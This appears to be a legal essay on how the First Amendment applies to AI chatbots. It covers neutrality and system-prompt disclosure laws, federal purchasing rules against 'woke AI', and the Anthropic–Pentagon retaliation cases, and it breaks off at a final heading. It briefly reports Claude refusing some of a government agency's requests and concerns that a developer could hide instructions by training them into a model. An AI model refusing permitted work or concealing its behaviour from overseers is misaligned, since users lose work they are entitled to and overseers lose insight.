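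Alito had wider doubts. He asked whether an AI algorithm's decisions are as expressive as a person's when even its programmers don't understand them, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* pointed out. He and Barrett are among four justices who have raised the question.

On McBrien's reading, developers would have good protection for their written rules about politics, which resemble a platform's community guidelines, but less for a political lean that no rule mentions. A model that agreed with each user's politics would be close to the kind of feed the footnote set aside.

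Barrett also noted that foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so it could matter who controls a platform's policies. DeepSeek might be unable to claim an editor's rights if its executives in China decide how the model handles politics. Its American users could still invoke their own First Amendment rights, as the readers of foreign propaganda did in Lamont.

### When the state may require access

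States have won some of these cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins (1980), California required a shopping centre to let high school students hand out pamphlets and collect signatures. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because the owner wasn't expressing anything by running a mall and hadn't said he objected to the pamphlets.

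In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools that opposed the military's policy on gay service members objected to a federal law that required them to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held that a school isn't speaking when it hosts job interviews. The schools also had to send out some notices for the recruiters, which the Court considered incidental to a rule about conduct. Kagan noted in *Moody* that the case would have been different if the law had affected what happened in the classroom.

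The cable television case *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* is more useful to a state because the companies there were speaking. Congress had made cable operators carry local broadcast stations. In 1994 the Court agreed that this interfered with the operators' editorial choices, but in 1997 it upheld the rule under intermediate scrutiny. Congress wanted to save local stations for households without cable, an aim unrelated to what the stations said. Texas cited *Turner* in *Moody*, and Kagan distinguished it on that ground.

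### "A chatbot shall present both sides"

Suppose a state passed this law: "A chatbot that answers a question about a disputed political issue shall present both sides." A user asks whether the US should ban assault weapons, and the chatbot argues for a ban because its developer trained it to take that position. The law would require the answer to include the case against a ban as well.

The state would probably compare the chatbot to the shopping centre in PruneYard and argue that the company only provides a place where text appears. The comparison is poor because shoppers can see that a student with a clipboard doesn't speak for the mall, and the mall would be the same business without him. The answer about assault weapons is the company's product, written in a style the company designed. FAIR is also a poor comparison, since the law would regulate the answer itself rather than a service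 that involves only incidental speech.

With those cases set aside, Tornillo and Pacific Gas come close to deciding the matter. A neutrality law would make the company publish an argument it had left out, only because it had published the opposite one. In Tornillo, no justice voted to uphold Florida's right of reply, even though it was open to candidates of every party. That weakens the defence supporters could argue, that a neutrality law favours neither party, unlike a compulsory flag salute.

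A court would then apply strict scrutiny, because the law singles out political subjects and an official has to read an answer to tell whether it complies. After *Moody*, political balance can't be the compelling interest. The state might say it wants well-informed voters, but judges would suspect that its real aim was still balance. The law would also have to be narrowly tailored, and the state could inform voters without restricting chatbots by publishing its own information about gun laws. A user who wants the other side can also usually get it by asking the same chatbot.

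Enforcement would also be a problem because an official, like the FCC's staff, would have to decide which opposing views count, including whether the gun control debate has two sides or five. The FTC avoided a similar task in 2004, when activists wanted it to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. Fentonmiller recalls that the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, replied that judging the news was a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency".

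Turner would help only if the state changed its aim. The state could, for instance, require a dominant phone maker to let customers choose between rival chatbots. Competition would then give people access to different views, without the state telling any company what its model should write.

Users could also challenge the law, but their right to listen is a weaker objection to it than to a ban, because the law adds an argument to what they receive and takes nothing away. A user who wants help with a one-sided speech has a stronger complaint, because the state would be putting the opponent's case into the draft. The legislature could exempt one-sided text that a user requests, which would resolve that complaint but not the developer's objection.

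A legislature might try to use the gap Barrett identified by applying the law only to a political lean the developer never intended. The developer would struggle to call such a lean its own message. But to comply, it would have to decide how its model should answer political questions, and those decisions look like the editing the Court protects. It could also avoid the law by adopting the lean as company policy.

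The result changes if courts accept Salib's view that a model's output is nobody's speech. The state would then need only a rational reason for the law, and wanting citizens to hear both sides would easily be enough. But a state could also order chatbots to present only the case for gun ownership, or only the case against it, and the developer would have no free-speech objection to that law either.

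### What a company can be made to disclose

Laws that require disclosure have a better chance of being upheld. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might have to pay court costs. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the state to discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. This test is much easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny.

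In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court limited the rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, mostly run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court found the rule did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It held by five votes to four that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

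X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) applied similar limits to a California law on social media. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how they enforced those rules. Elon Musk's platform X sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the reports would make companies reveal their opinions on contentious questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail.

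In *Moody*, the Supreme Court kept the *Zauderer* test for the requirement that platforms explain why they remove content, and told the lower courts to decide whether the requirement unduly burdened expression. One of those courts had already thought it did, because a large platform would have to give users millions of explanations a day.

### "Publish the system prompt"

Suppose the state replaces its both-sides law with a shorter one: "A company that offers a chatbot to the public shall publish its system prompt." The company could still instruct its model however it likes, as long as people can read the instructions.

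Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the FTC's plan for companies to disclose ideological goals, but they think a law requiring companies to disclose their system prompts might be constitutional. The prompt already exists, so a company wouldn't have to write anything new or take a position. Making a company announce that it puts ideology before accuracy would force it to describe itself in the government's terms, which the three groups compare to a loyalty oath. They also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

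The law meets most of Zauderer's conditions. The company's instructions to its model are a fact about its own product. The burden is light, since xAI already publishes Grok's prompts. Disclosure would also serve a real purpose, because users discovered Grok's 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump by obtaining its prompt.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the disclosure be "uncontroversial." Grok's instruction showed what somebody at xAI thought about accusations of misinformation, and X Corp. protects companies from having to reveal opinions of that kind. A newspaper would object to a law that made it publish its editor's instructions to reporters. The best reply is that the hypothetical law covers the whole prompt, whatever it contains, while California's law singled out the most contentious subjects. A law that demanded only the instructions about politics would be much more like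 the one that X defeated. The hypothetical law would probably survive, but this is uncertain, partly because courts disagree about how far Zauderer applies beyond advertising.

The closest real case also involves Musk, whose company xAI asked a federal court to block a California law on training data. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to the state's residents, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI said that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. Sokhansanj (2026) called the law "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

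Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI lost because it lacked evidence, and he didn't rule out a different result later. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a company must show a greater likelihood than that to block a law at this stage.

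xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where X Corp. is binding precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute has asked the judges there to uphold Bernal's decision on the free-speech claim. Its announcement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

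Publishing the prompt would reveal only part of what makes a model lean politically, and a company that wanted to hide an instruction could train the behaviour into the model instead. A state might therefore want to make each company publish an assessment of its model's political bias, but that would be much harder to defend. Sokhansanj and a coauthor wrote, in a passage the three groups quote, that training-data laws are easier to defend when they require facts, such as the sources of the data, than when they require judgments about possible bias. A law could instead require a score on a named test, which might be factual enough to avoid this problem. However, the groups think existing benchmarks are too flawed for a legal mandate, and the law would also be adopting that test's definition of the political middle.

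## How far may the government go as a customer?

An agency that wants a balanced chatbot for its own staff can require one in the contract, even though courts would probably strike down a law that made every chatbot present both sides. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse them and keep selling its model to everyone else, so the purchase doesn't stop anyone from speaking. An agency that buys writing also has to judge its content, or it couldn't choose between two training manuals. Some of what it buys becomes government speech, the state's own message, which doesn't have to be neutral between viewpoints. A health department, for example, can run advertisements against smoking without giving tobacco companies equal time.

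The government has much less freedom when it uses its money to control what a company says to other people. Courts call it an unconstitutional condition when the government offers a benefit on terms that make the recipient give up a constitutional right. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) that someone who objects to a condition on federal money normally has to decline the money, but that the government still may not deny a benefit on a basis that infringes freedom of speech.

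### Cases that favour the government

In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, limits on what federally funded family planning projects could say about abortion. Congress had barred the grants from programmes that used abortion as a method of family planning, so the health department told the projects not to advocate abortion or refer a woman to an abortion provider, even if she asked. The Court reasoned that Congress may pay for one way of dealing with a problem without paying for the alternatives, and may check that the money goes where it intended. The clinics could still promote abortion through other projects, as long as they kept those physically and financially separate.

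The government can also use vague standards when it hands out money. In 1990 Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when judging grant applications. Karen Finley and three other performance artists challenged the standard after the agency rejected their applications. In NEA v. Finley (1998), the Court upheld it 8–1. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that such vague language could be a serious problem in a criminal law but did much less harm when the government acted as a patron. She added that the case would be different if the agency used its discretion to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

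Finley weakens one of the sellers' main complaints about AI contracts, that nobody can test for "ideological dogmas". But a seller can lose more than an artist whose grant application fails. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warned that breaking a "material" requirement could lead to exclusion from future contracts or liability under the False Claims Act. That act lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly made false claims. A court might be less tolerant of vague wording that exposed a seller to those penalties.

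The Court also sided with the government in a case about software, United States v. American Library Association (2003). It upheld Congress's requirement that public libraries taking federal money for internet access install filters, mainly to block pornography. Four justices reasoned that libraries wanting to offer unfiltered access could do so without federal help.

### Cases that limit it

Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez (2001) concerned federal grants for lawyers who represent poor people. Congress barred these lawyers from challenging existing welfare law. A lawyer could argue that an office had miscalculated a client's benefits, but not that the statute itself was unconstitutional. The Court struck down the restriction 5–4. The lawyers spoke for their clients, often against the government, so the government couldn't treat their arguments as its own message. The restriction also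 distorted the work of the courts by keeping valid arguments from judges.

The Open Society case concerned grants for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress had barred anyone from using the money to promote prostitution and required every recipient to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several organisations wanted to stay neutral because a public stance could alienate some governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes. They challenged only the policy requirement and won by six votes to two. The requirement went beyond controlling how recipients spent the money, which the ban already did, and made them profess a belief. An organisation can't oppose prostitution while spending federal money and then claim neutrality "on its own time and dime".

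The government had suggested that the organisations set up affiliates to express a different view. Roberts answered that a clearly separate affiliate wouldn't express the organisation's own beliefs, while one closely identified with it would make the organisation look hypocritical.

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions from 1996 protect contractors from punishment for their politics. Keen Umbehr, who hauled trash for a Kansas county, often criticised its three commissioners, and they ended his contract. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr, the Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from retaliation for their speech. Judges must weigh the contractor's rights against the government's interests as a contracting party, much as they do for public employees.

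In O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake, the owner of a towing company refused to donate to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported his opponent. The city then removed the company from the list of firms it called for towing. The Court ruled that the owner had a valid First Amendment claim. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that if contractors had less protection than employees, governments could escape liability by relabelling jobs. According to *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, a summary by the free speech group FIRE, the city could still defend itself, for example by proving that it would have dropped the company anyway.

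### The working rule

Together, these cases suggest a rule: a condition may govern what the money buys, but not what the recipient says elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) reached much the same conclusion, saying that the government has "wide latitude" over the message its money conveys within a federal programme but may not control speech outside it. (Velazquez is a partial exception, because the Court struck down a limit on work that the grants themselves paid for.)

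Officials could try to avoid the rule by defining a programme very broadly. The Energy Department, for example, could say it is buying from companies that don't spread ideology, rather than buying a balanced chatbot. The programme would then cover everything those companies publish, not only the chatbot. Roberts admitted that the line was "hardly clear", but said that Congress can't turn every condition into part of a programme's definition.

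The wording of an AI policy can therefore matter a great deal. Executive Order 14319 sets principles for the models agencies buy. The AI Action Plan, the administration's broader strategy from the same month, recommended contracting only with developers "who ensure that their systems are objective", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Read literally, the plan covers all of a developer's systems, including those the government never buys.

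Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in the Open Society case, thought the distinction between speech inside and outside a programme had little to do with the First Amendment. He argued that the Constitution forbids coercing speech, and that an organisation that can turn down a grant isn't being coerced. He also noted that money is fungible, so a federal grant frees an organisation's own funds for causes the government opposes, though the majority found no evidence that this was happening. His reasoning would allow almost any AI contract term relevant to the purchase, but only Justice Clarence Thomas joined his dissent.

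### A neutral model for one agency

An agency could easily defend ordering a politically neutral chatbot for its own use if it let the developer sell whatever it liked to everybody else. The developer would be much like a speechwriter, who can't complain when a client rejects a draft. Current purchasing terms mostly work this way.

The Energy Department, for example, could probably order a chatbot that promotes nuclear power instead of a neutral one, since governments ordinarily promote energy policies.

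Velazquez might protect some uses even here. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs could pay for a chatbot that helps veterans appeal its decisions, under a contract that bars the chatbot from suggesting that any of the department's rules are illegal. The chatbot would be writing for the veteran, as a legal aid lawyer speaks for a client, and the department would be protecting its rules from challenge. Most agency chatbots, which summarise documents or explain how to fill in a form, don't raise this problem.

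### One model for everybody

The legal position changes if the contract requires the developer to change the model it sells to all its customers. A developer often serves millions of customers from identical copies of the same weights. If the government makes it retrain those weights so that the model stops favouring a wealth tax, a student who asks about wealth taxes at home also gets a different answer. A contract for the government's own chatbot would then change what the company tells the public.

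The closest precedent is FCC v. League of Women Voters (1984), which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in the Open Society case. Congress had banned public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials. A station that got 1% of its budget from the government couldn't editorialise even with private money, because the law gave it no way to keep its federal and private money separate. The Court struck down the ban. A year earlier, it had upheld a rule that charities with a certain tax exemption couldn't do substantial lobbying. A charity could still lobby through a separate organisation, and the Court didn't consider that requirement unduly burdensome.

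A court would therefore want to know whether a developer could keep the government's version separate, which is often possible. The easiest way is to add a system prompt for the agency's users only, but that may not be enough to remove a political lean. A developer can also fine-tune a second copy of the model for the government, leaving the public one unchanged. This costs more because the company has to test and run two models and repeat the work for every new release.

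Anthropic already sells the government separate models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 when the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the agency's problem. Both examples suggest that a large developer can treat the government differently from the public, though neither involved political lean.

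If the contract allows a separate version, a developer that changes its public model anyway probably has no constitutional claim, even if it did so to save money. The clinics in Rust also had to pay to keep their funded work separate. But a contract that required the change in every copy, or banned separate versions, would look much more like the ban on editorials. A small company that couldn't afford a second model would have a weaker argument, since it could still turn down the contract.

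The government may therefore be able to influence public chatbots without breaking the rule, if developers find it cheaper to offer everyone one neutral model than to offer separate models to the government and the public. Crowell & Moring call the government the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, and Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) predicted that the order would affect the whole industry. The cases restrict the terms the government can impose, but they don't require it to stop companies from choosing to offer a single model.

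An open-weight developer is less able to give different customers different models. It could publish a second set of weights for the government, but a contract that controlled the original set would also control what the public received.

### Barred for what the public chatbot says

Suppose a developer offers the agency a separate model that passes every test, and the agency refuses to buy it because the developer's public chatbot criticises the president. This is close to Umbehr because the agency doesn't object to the product, just as the commissioners didn't object to how Umbehr hauled trash.

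The government has a better argument here than the county did. Criticising commissioners shows nothing about a person's ability to collect trash, but a public chatbot's answers may show how the company's other models will behave. If the agency would be buying the same model, or one with the same training, it can reasonably test the public version and reject the model if the answers are slanted. A useful test is whether the company could win the contract by supplying a better model. If the agency would reject any model the company supplied, it is punishing the company for what it says elsewhere.

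Proving this could be difficult, because an agency choosing between several bids can usually find another reason to reject one, such as price. The Court also limited its ruling in Umbehr to contractors with an existing commercial relationship and left open whether new bidders have the same protection. Some lower courts have gone further. The Ninth Circuit, for example, has applied the balancing test to a refusal to award contracts.

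Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California considered the balancing test in August 2026, in a dispute about military uses of Claude. The administration had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. She held that the test didn't apply, because these measures went far beyond managing a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she didn't rule on Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination.

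In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but can still use it for other customers, as the court noted in an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The two rulings rest on different statutes, so they are only rough evidence of how a court would treat a political chatbot. But they fit the idea that the government is less likely to lose in court when it limits a ban to its own work.

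### Does naming only one side's "dogmas" break the rule?

Critics of Executive Order 14319 say that it discriminates by viewpoint because DEI is the only "ideological dogma" it names. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out, in a news story carried by Jewish World Review, that the order also lists ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and that it rules out some left-leaning views but no right-leaning ones. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argued that companies would in practice have to conform to the administration's ideology. Axios reported that David Sacks, who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", which gives the critics some support.

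The critics are right about the text, and a law with the same wording for private chatbots would be very hard to defend in court. But the government can reply that an agency's chatbot is government speech, and that the government doesn't have to be neutral about its own message. Scalia wrote in dissent in the Open Society case that the First Amendment "does not mandate a viewpoint-neutral government", since every government has to prefer some ideas to others. The majority didn't dispute that point. An administration that opposes DEI can leave it out of its leaflets, and probably out of its chatbots.

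This reply works only when the government is the speaker. In Rosenberger v. University of Virginia (1995), a public university paid the printing costs of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine. The Court ruled against the university because it was funding the students' speech, not its own. A chatbot on an agency's website clearly speaks for the agency. It is less clear who is speaking when a scientist at a government laboratory uses a model to draft a paper under her own name, or when a public university provides a model to its students.

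The order's language also makes the reply awkward, because the order calls for neutrality, while the government-speech argument depends on the government being entitled to take a side. The government's lawyers could avoid the contradiction by saying that DEI is just an example of bias and that agencies will treat conservative slant the same way. That would be more convincing if agencies rejected a model for conservative slant.

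The order's one-sided wording probably isn't enough to make it unconstitutional when a contract covers only the agency's own chatbot. The wording would matter much more if an agency demanded changes to a company's public model or rejected the company because of that model's answers. The government couldn't then claim to be choosing its own message, and the order's focus on DEI would be evidence that officials wanted to suppress a viewpoint.

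### Has any court ruled on the purchasing rules?

No court appears to have ruled on Executive Order 14319 or the contract terms that followed it. Within weeks of the signing, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein asked in an essay whether the order was a lawful use of the government's purchasing power or a First Amendment violation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) quotes the essay.

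A February 2026 ruling on two other orders gives some idea of how a challenge might go. The orders told agencies to end DEI programmes in federal grants and contracts. Baltimore, a professors' association and a group representing university diversity officers had persuaded a lower court to block parts of them. A unanimous Fourth Circuit panel lifted the block, in an opinion by Chief Judge Diaz (2026), largely because the orders were instructions to agencies that affected the challengers only indirectly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*.

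Executive Order 14319 is also an instruction to agencies, so a challenge to its text alone could fail for the same reason. But the comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot with a political slant breaks no law. One of the orders, the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted, required contractors to certify only that they had no DEI programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. The Fourth Circuit also left people free to challenge particular enforcement actions. An AI company would probably have a better chance with such a challenge, especially if an agency had demanded changes to its public model.

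In a preliminary ruling in October 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to block a newer order that makes contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that the challengers hadn't shown a likely free-speech violation.

AI companies have practical reasons not to bring a test case. The government is a valuable customer, and the GSA removed the most disputed wording from its clause in October. The first dispute over the neutrality terms might instead come from a competitor. Crowell & Moring listed bid protests, in which a losing bidder challenges a contract award, among the risks for sellers. If the loser argued that the winning model was politically biased, whoever heard the protest might have to decide what the terms require before any court had ruled on their constitutionality.

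## When do official threats and retaliation break the law?

Officials don't need a law or a contract to press a company to change its chatbot. They can criticise the company as harshly as they like and try to persuade it. But they may not suppress speech by threatening the company with government power (coercion), or punish it for what it has already said (retaliation). Courts apply a separate test to each.

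### From persuasion to coercion

In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had unconstitutionally censored books by implicitly threatening distributors with prosecution. The commission, created to protect young people from harmful reading, couldn't ban a book or fine anyone. It sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable for under-18s, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It also gave the lists to the police, and an officer visited one wholesaler to ask what he had done about them. The wholesaler stopped selling the listed titles to stay out of court. The Court reasoned that people don't lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

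NRA v. Vullo (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she publicly urged those companies to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. That alone might have been lawful persuasion, but the NRA alleged that she had also met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. It asked whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

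Lower courts had developed four factors for answering that question, and the Supreme Court found them useful:

- The official's word choice and tone. A calm voice doesn't rule out a threat, as Bantam Books shows.
- The official's regulatory power. Vullo could investigate Lloyd's and fine it, so her requests were hard to ignore.
- How the target understood the message. Lloyd's agreed to drop the NRA's business, which suggests that it saw a threat.
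- Whether the official mentioned consequences. An offer of leniency counts, because it implies harsher treatment for a company that refuses.

Some of the NRA's insurance broke New York law, but the Court held that this didn't excuse Vullo. By the same logic, the FTC couldn't use a real consumer-law violation to pressure a company into making its model's answers about a president more favorable.

The NRA won on the principle but recovered no money. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted.

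### Proving that pressure changed anything

Many plaintiffs never reach the coercion test because they lack standing, which requires them to show an injury that the official caused and that a court order could fix.

In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social media users sued to stop the Biden administration from pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. Justice Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started before much of the pressure. The plaintiffs therefore had to connect particular restrictions to particular officials, and most couldn't. They also had to show that officials were likely to cause more restrictions, but the pressure had largely faded. Justice Alito, dissenting with two others, thought that one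 of the users had shown enough to sue and that the officials had broken the law.

Chatbot users would have a harder time. People whose posts disappear at least know what they have lost, whereas a retrained model just gives a different answer. Suppose an official phones a company in March to complain that its chatbot is unfair to the president's tariffs, and the version released in May describes them more favorably. The call might be the reason, but the company might also have been responding to customers or trying to make the model more balanced, or the change might be an accidental side effect of training on another subject.

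A plaintiff would need access to the March version and would have to put the same questions to both versions many times, since answers vary by chance. The case would be stronger if the answers had changed much more on tariffs than on topics the official never mentioned, and if rival models hadn't changed in the same way, but this evidence would still be circumstantial. The plaintiff would have much better proof with a note of the call, a message telling staff to act on it, and new training examples or grading instructions dated soon afterwards. The plaintiff would also have to address any evidence that the company had planned the change before March. Courts don't usually make a company hand over internal records until a lawsuit has survived its first challenge, so the case might depend on a leak.

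A user who sues faces two more obstacles. First, Murthy required a listener to have a specific connection to the speaker before the removal of that speaker's post counts as an injury to the listener. A regular user of the chatbot might have such a connection, but that is untested. Second, an order telling officials to stop wouldn't make the company restore the old model. Damages are also unlikely if the official is federal, because in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Court refused to let people sue individual federal officers for damages for First Amendment retaliation, and it would probably treat coercion the same way.

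The company itself would have a much better case, since it knows who called and what it changed. But it may have a lot to lose by suing its regulator or a large customer.

### Punishment for speech

Retaliation claims are easier to bring because the target usually knows about the punishment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California requires a plaintiff to show three things:

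- The plaintiff engaged in protected speech.
- The government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
- The speech was a substantial motivating factor in the action.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Proving that it could have done so for a lawful reason isn't enough.

An official's demand for documents can be illegal retaliation, even without a fine or a lost contract. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that blocked the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had criticised Elon Musk's platform X. The court thought the investigation was probably retaliation. An AI company could make the same argument about demands like those Missouri's attorney general sent in 2025, if it could show that they were punishment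 for its speech. It would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answers are the company's speech.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about what the military could use Claude for. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance laws weren't written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

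Both sides also argued in public. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

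The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by people with no idea of the real world. About an hour later Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He ordered the risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two different laws. Anthropic (2026) said in a court brief that it therefore had to sue twice. A California trial court could review the designation under the older law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, but only the D.C. Circuit could review the designation under the other, a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

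### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. She issued a final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August.

The government had argued that the dispute was only about contract terms, not speech. Lin answered that Amodei was taking part in a public debate about the limits of military AI, and that speech doesn't lose protection because it comes up in a negotiation. She cited Vullo, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a similar attempt to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to speech. The government didn't dispute that its measures could discourage others from speaking. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and 38 people working in AI told the court that the measures chilled professional debate.

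Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words in assessing their motive. Apart from the two social media posts, the main evidence was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

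The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It had tolerated Amodei's views on AI safety for years and acted only when he rejected the contract term. It also kept negotiating after he went public, which an official seeking revenge would be unlikely to do. Lin wasn't persuaded. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody had called the company a risk until the dispute reached the press. She took the continued talks as a sign that officials wanted both to reach a deal and to punish Anthropic publicly.

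She also found that the designation broke the older law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Anthropic couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version first.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why an agency that oversees mortgage finance also had to stop using Claude.

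### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case was pending. MeriTalk reported that the judges thought Anthropic's interests were mainly financial and that the company hadn't shown the designation was chilling its speech during the lawsuit.

On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority agreed that Amodei's advocacy was protected speech but found no causal link between it and Anthropic's exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

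The 2018 law also suits the government better. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is needed. Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model, but it shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the military can't keep using an old one forever. The Pentagon was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Michael took this as a sign that the company might stop its software from working, while Anthropic said it was a misunderstanding.

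Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She thought that "manipulate" required deception and that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

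The two courts disagree about motive partly because the evidence for each motive is hard to separate. Amodei refused the contract term and made his public statement on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which one the government was reacting to. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view of the narrow exclusion. But the refusal can't easily explain a government-wide ban or an order cutting contractors' private ties with Anthropic. Of the two courts, only Lin's had those measures before it. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the older law.

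### Where the appeals stand

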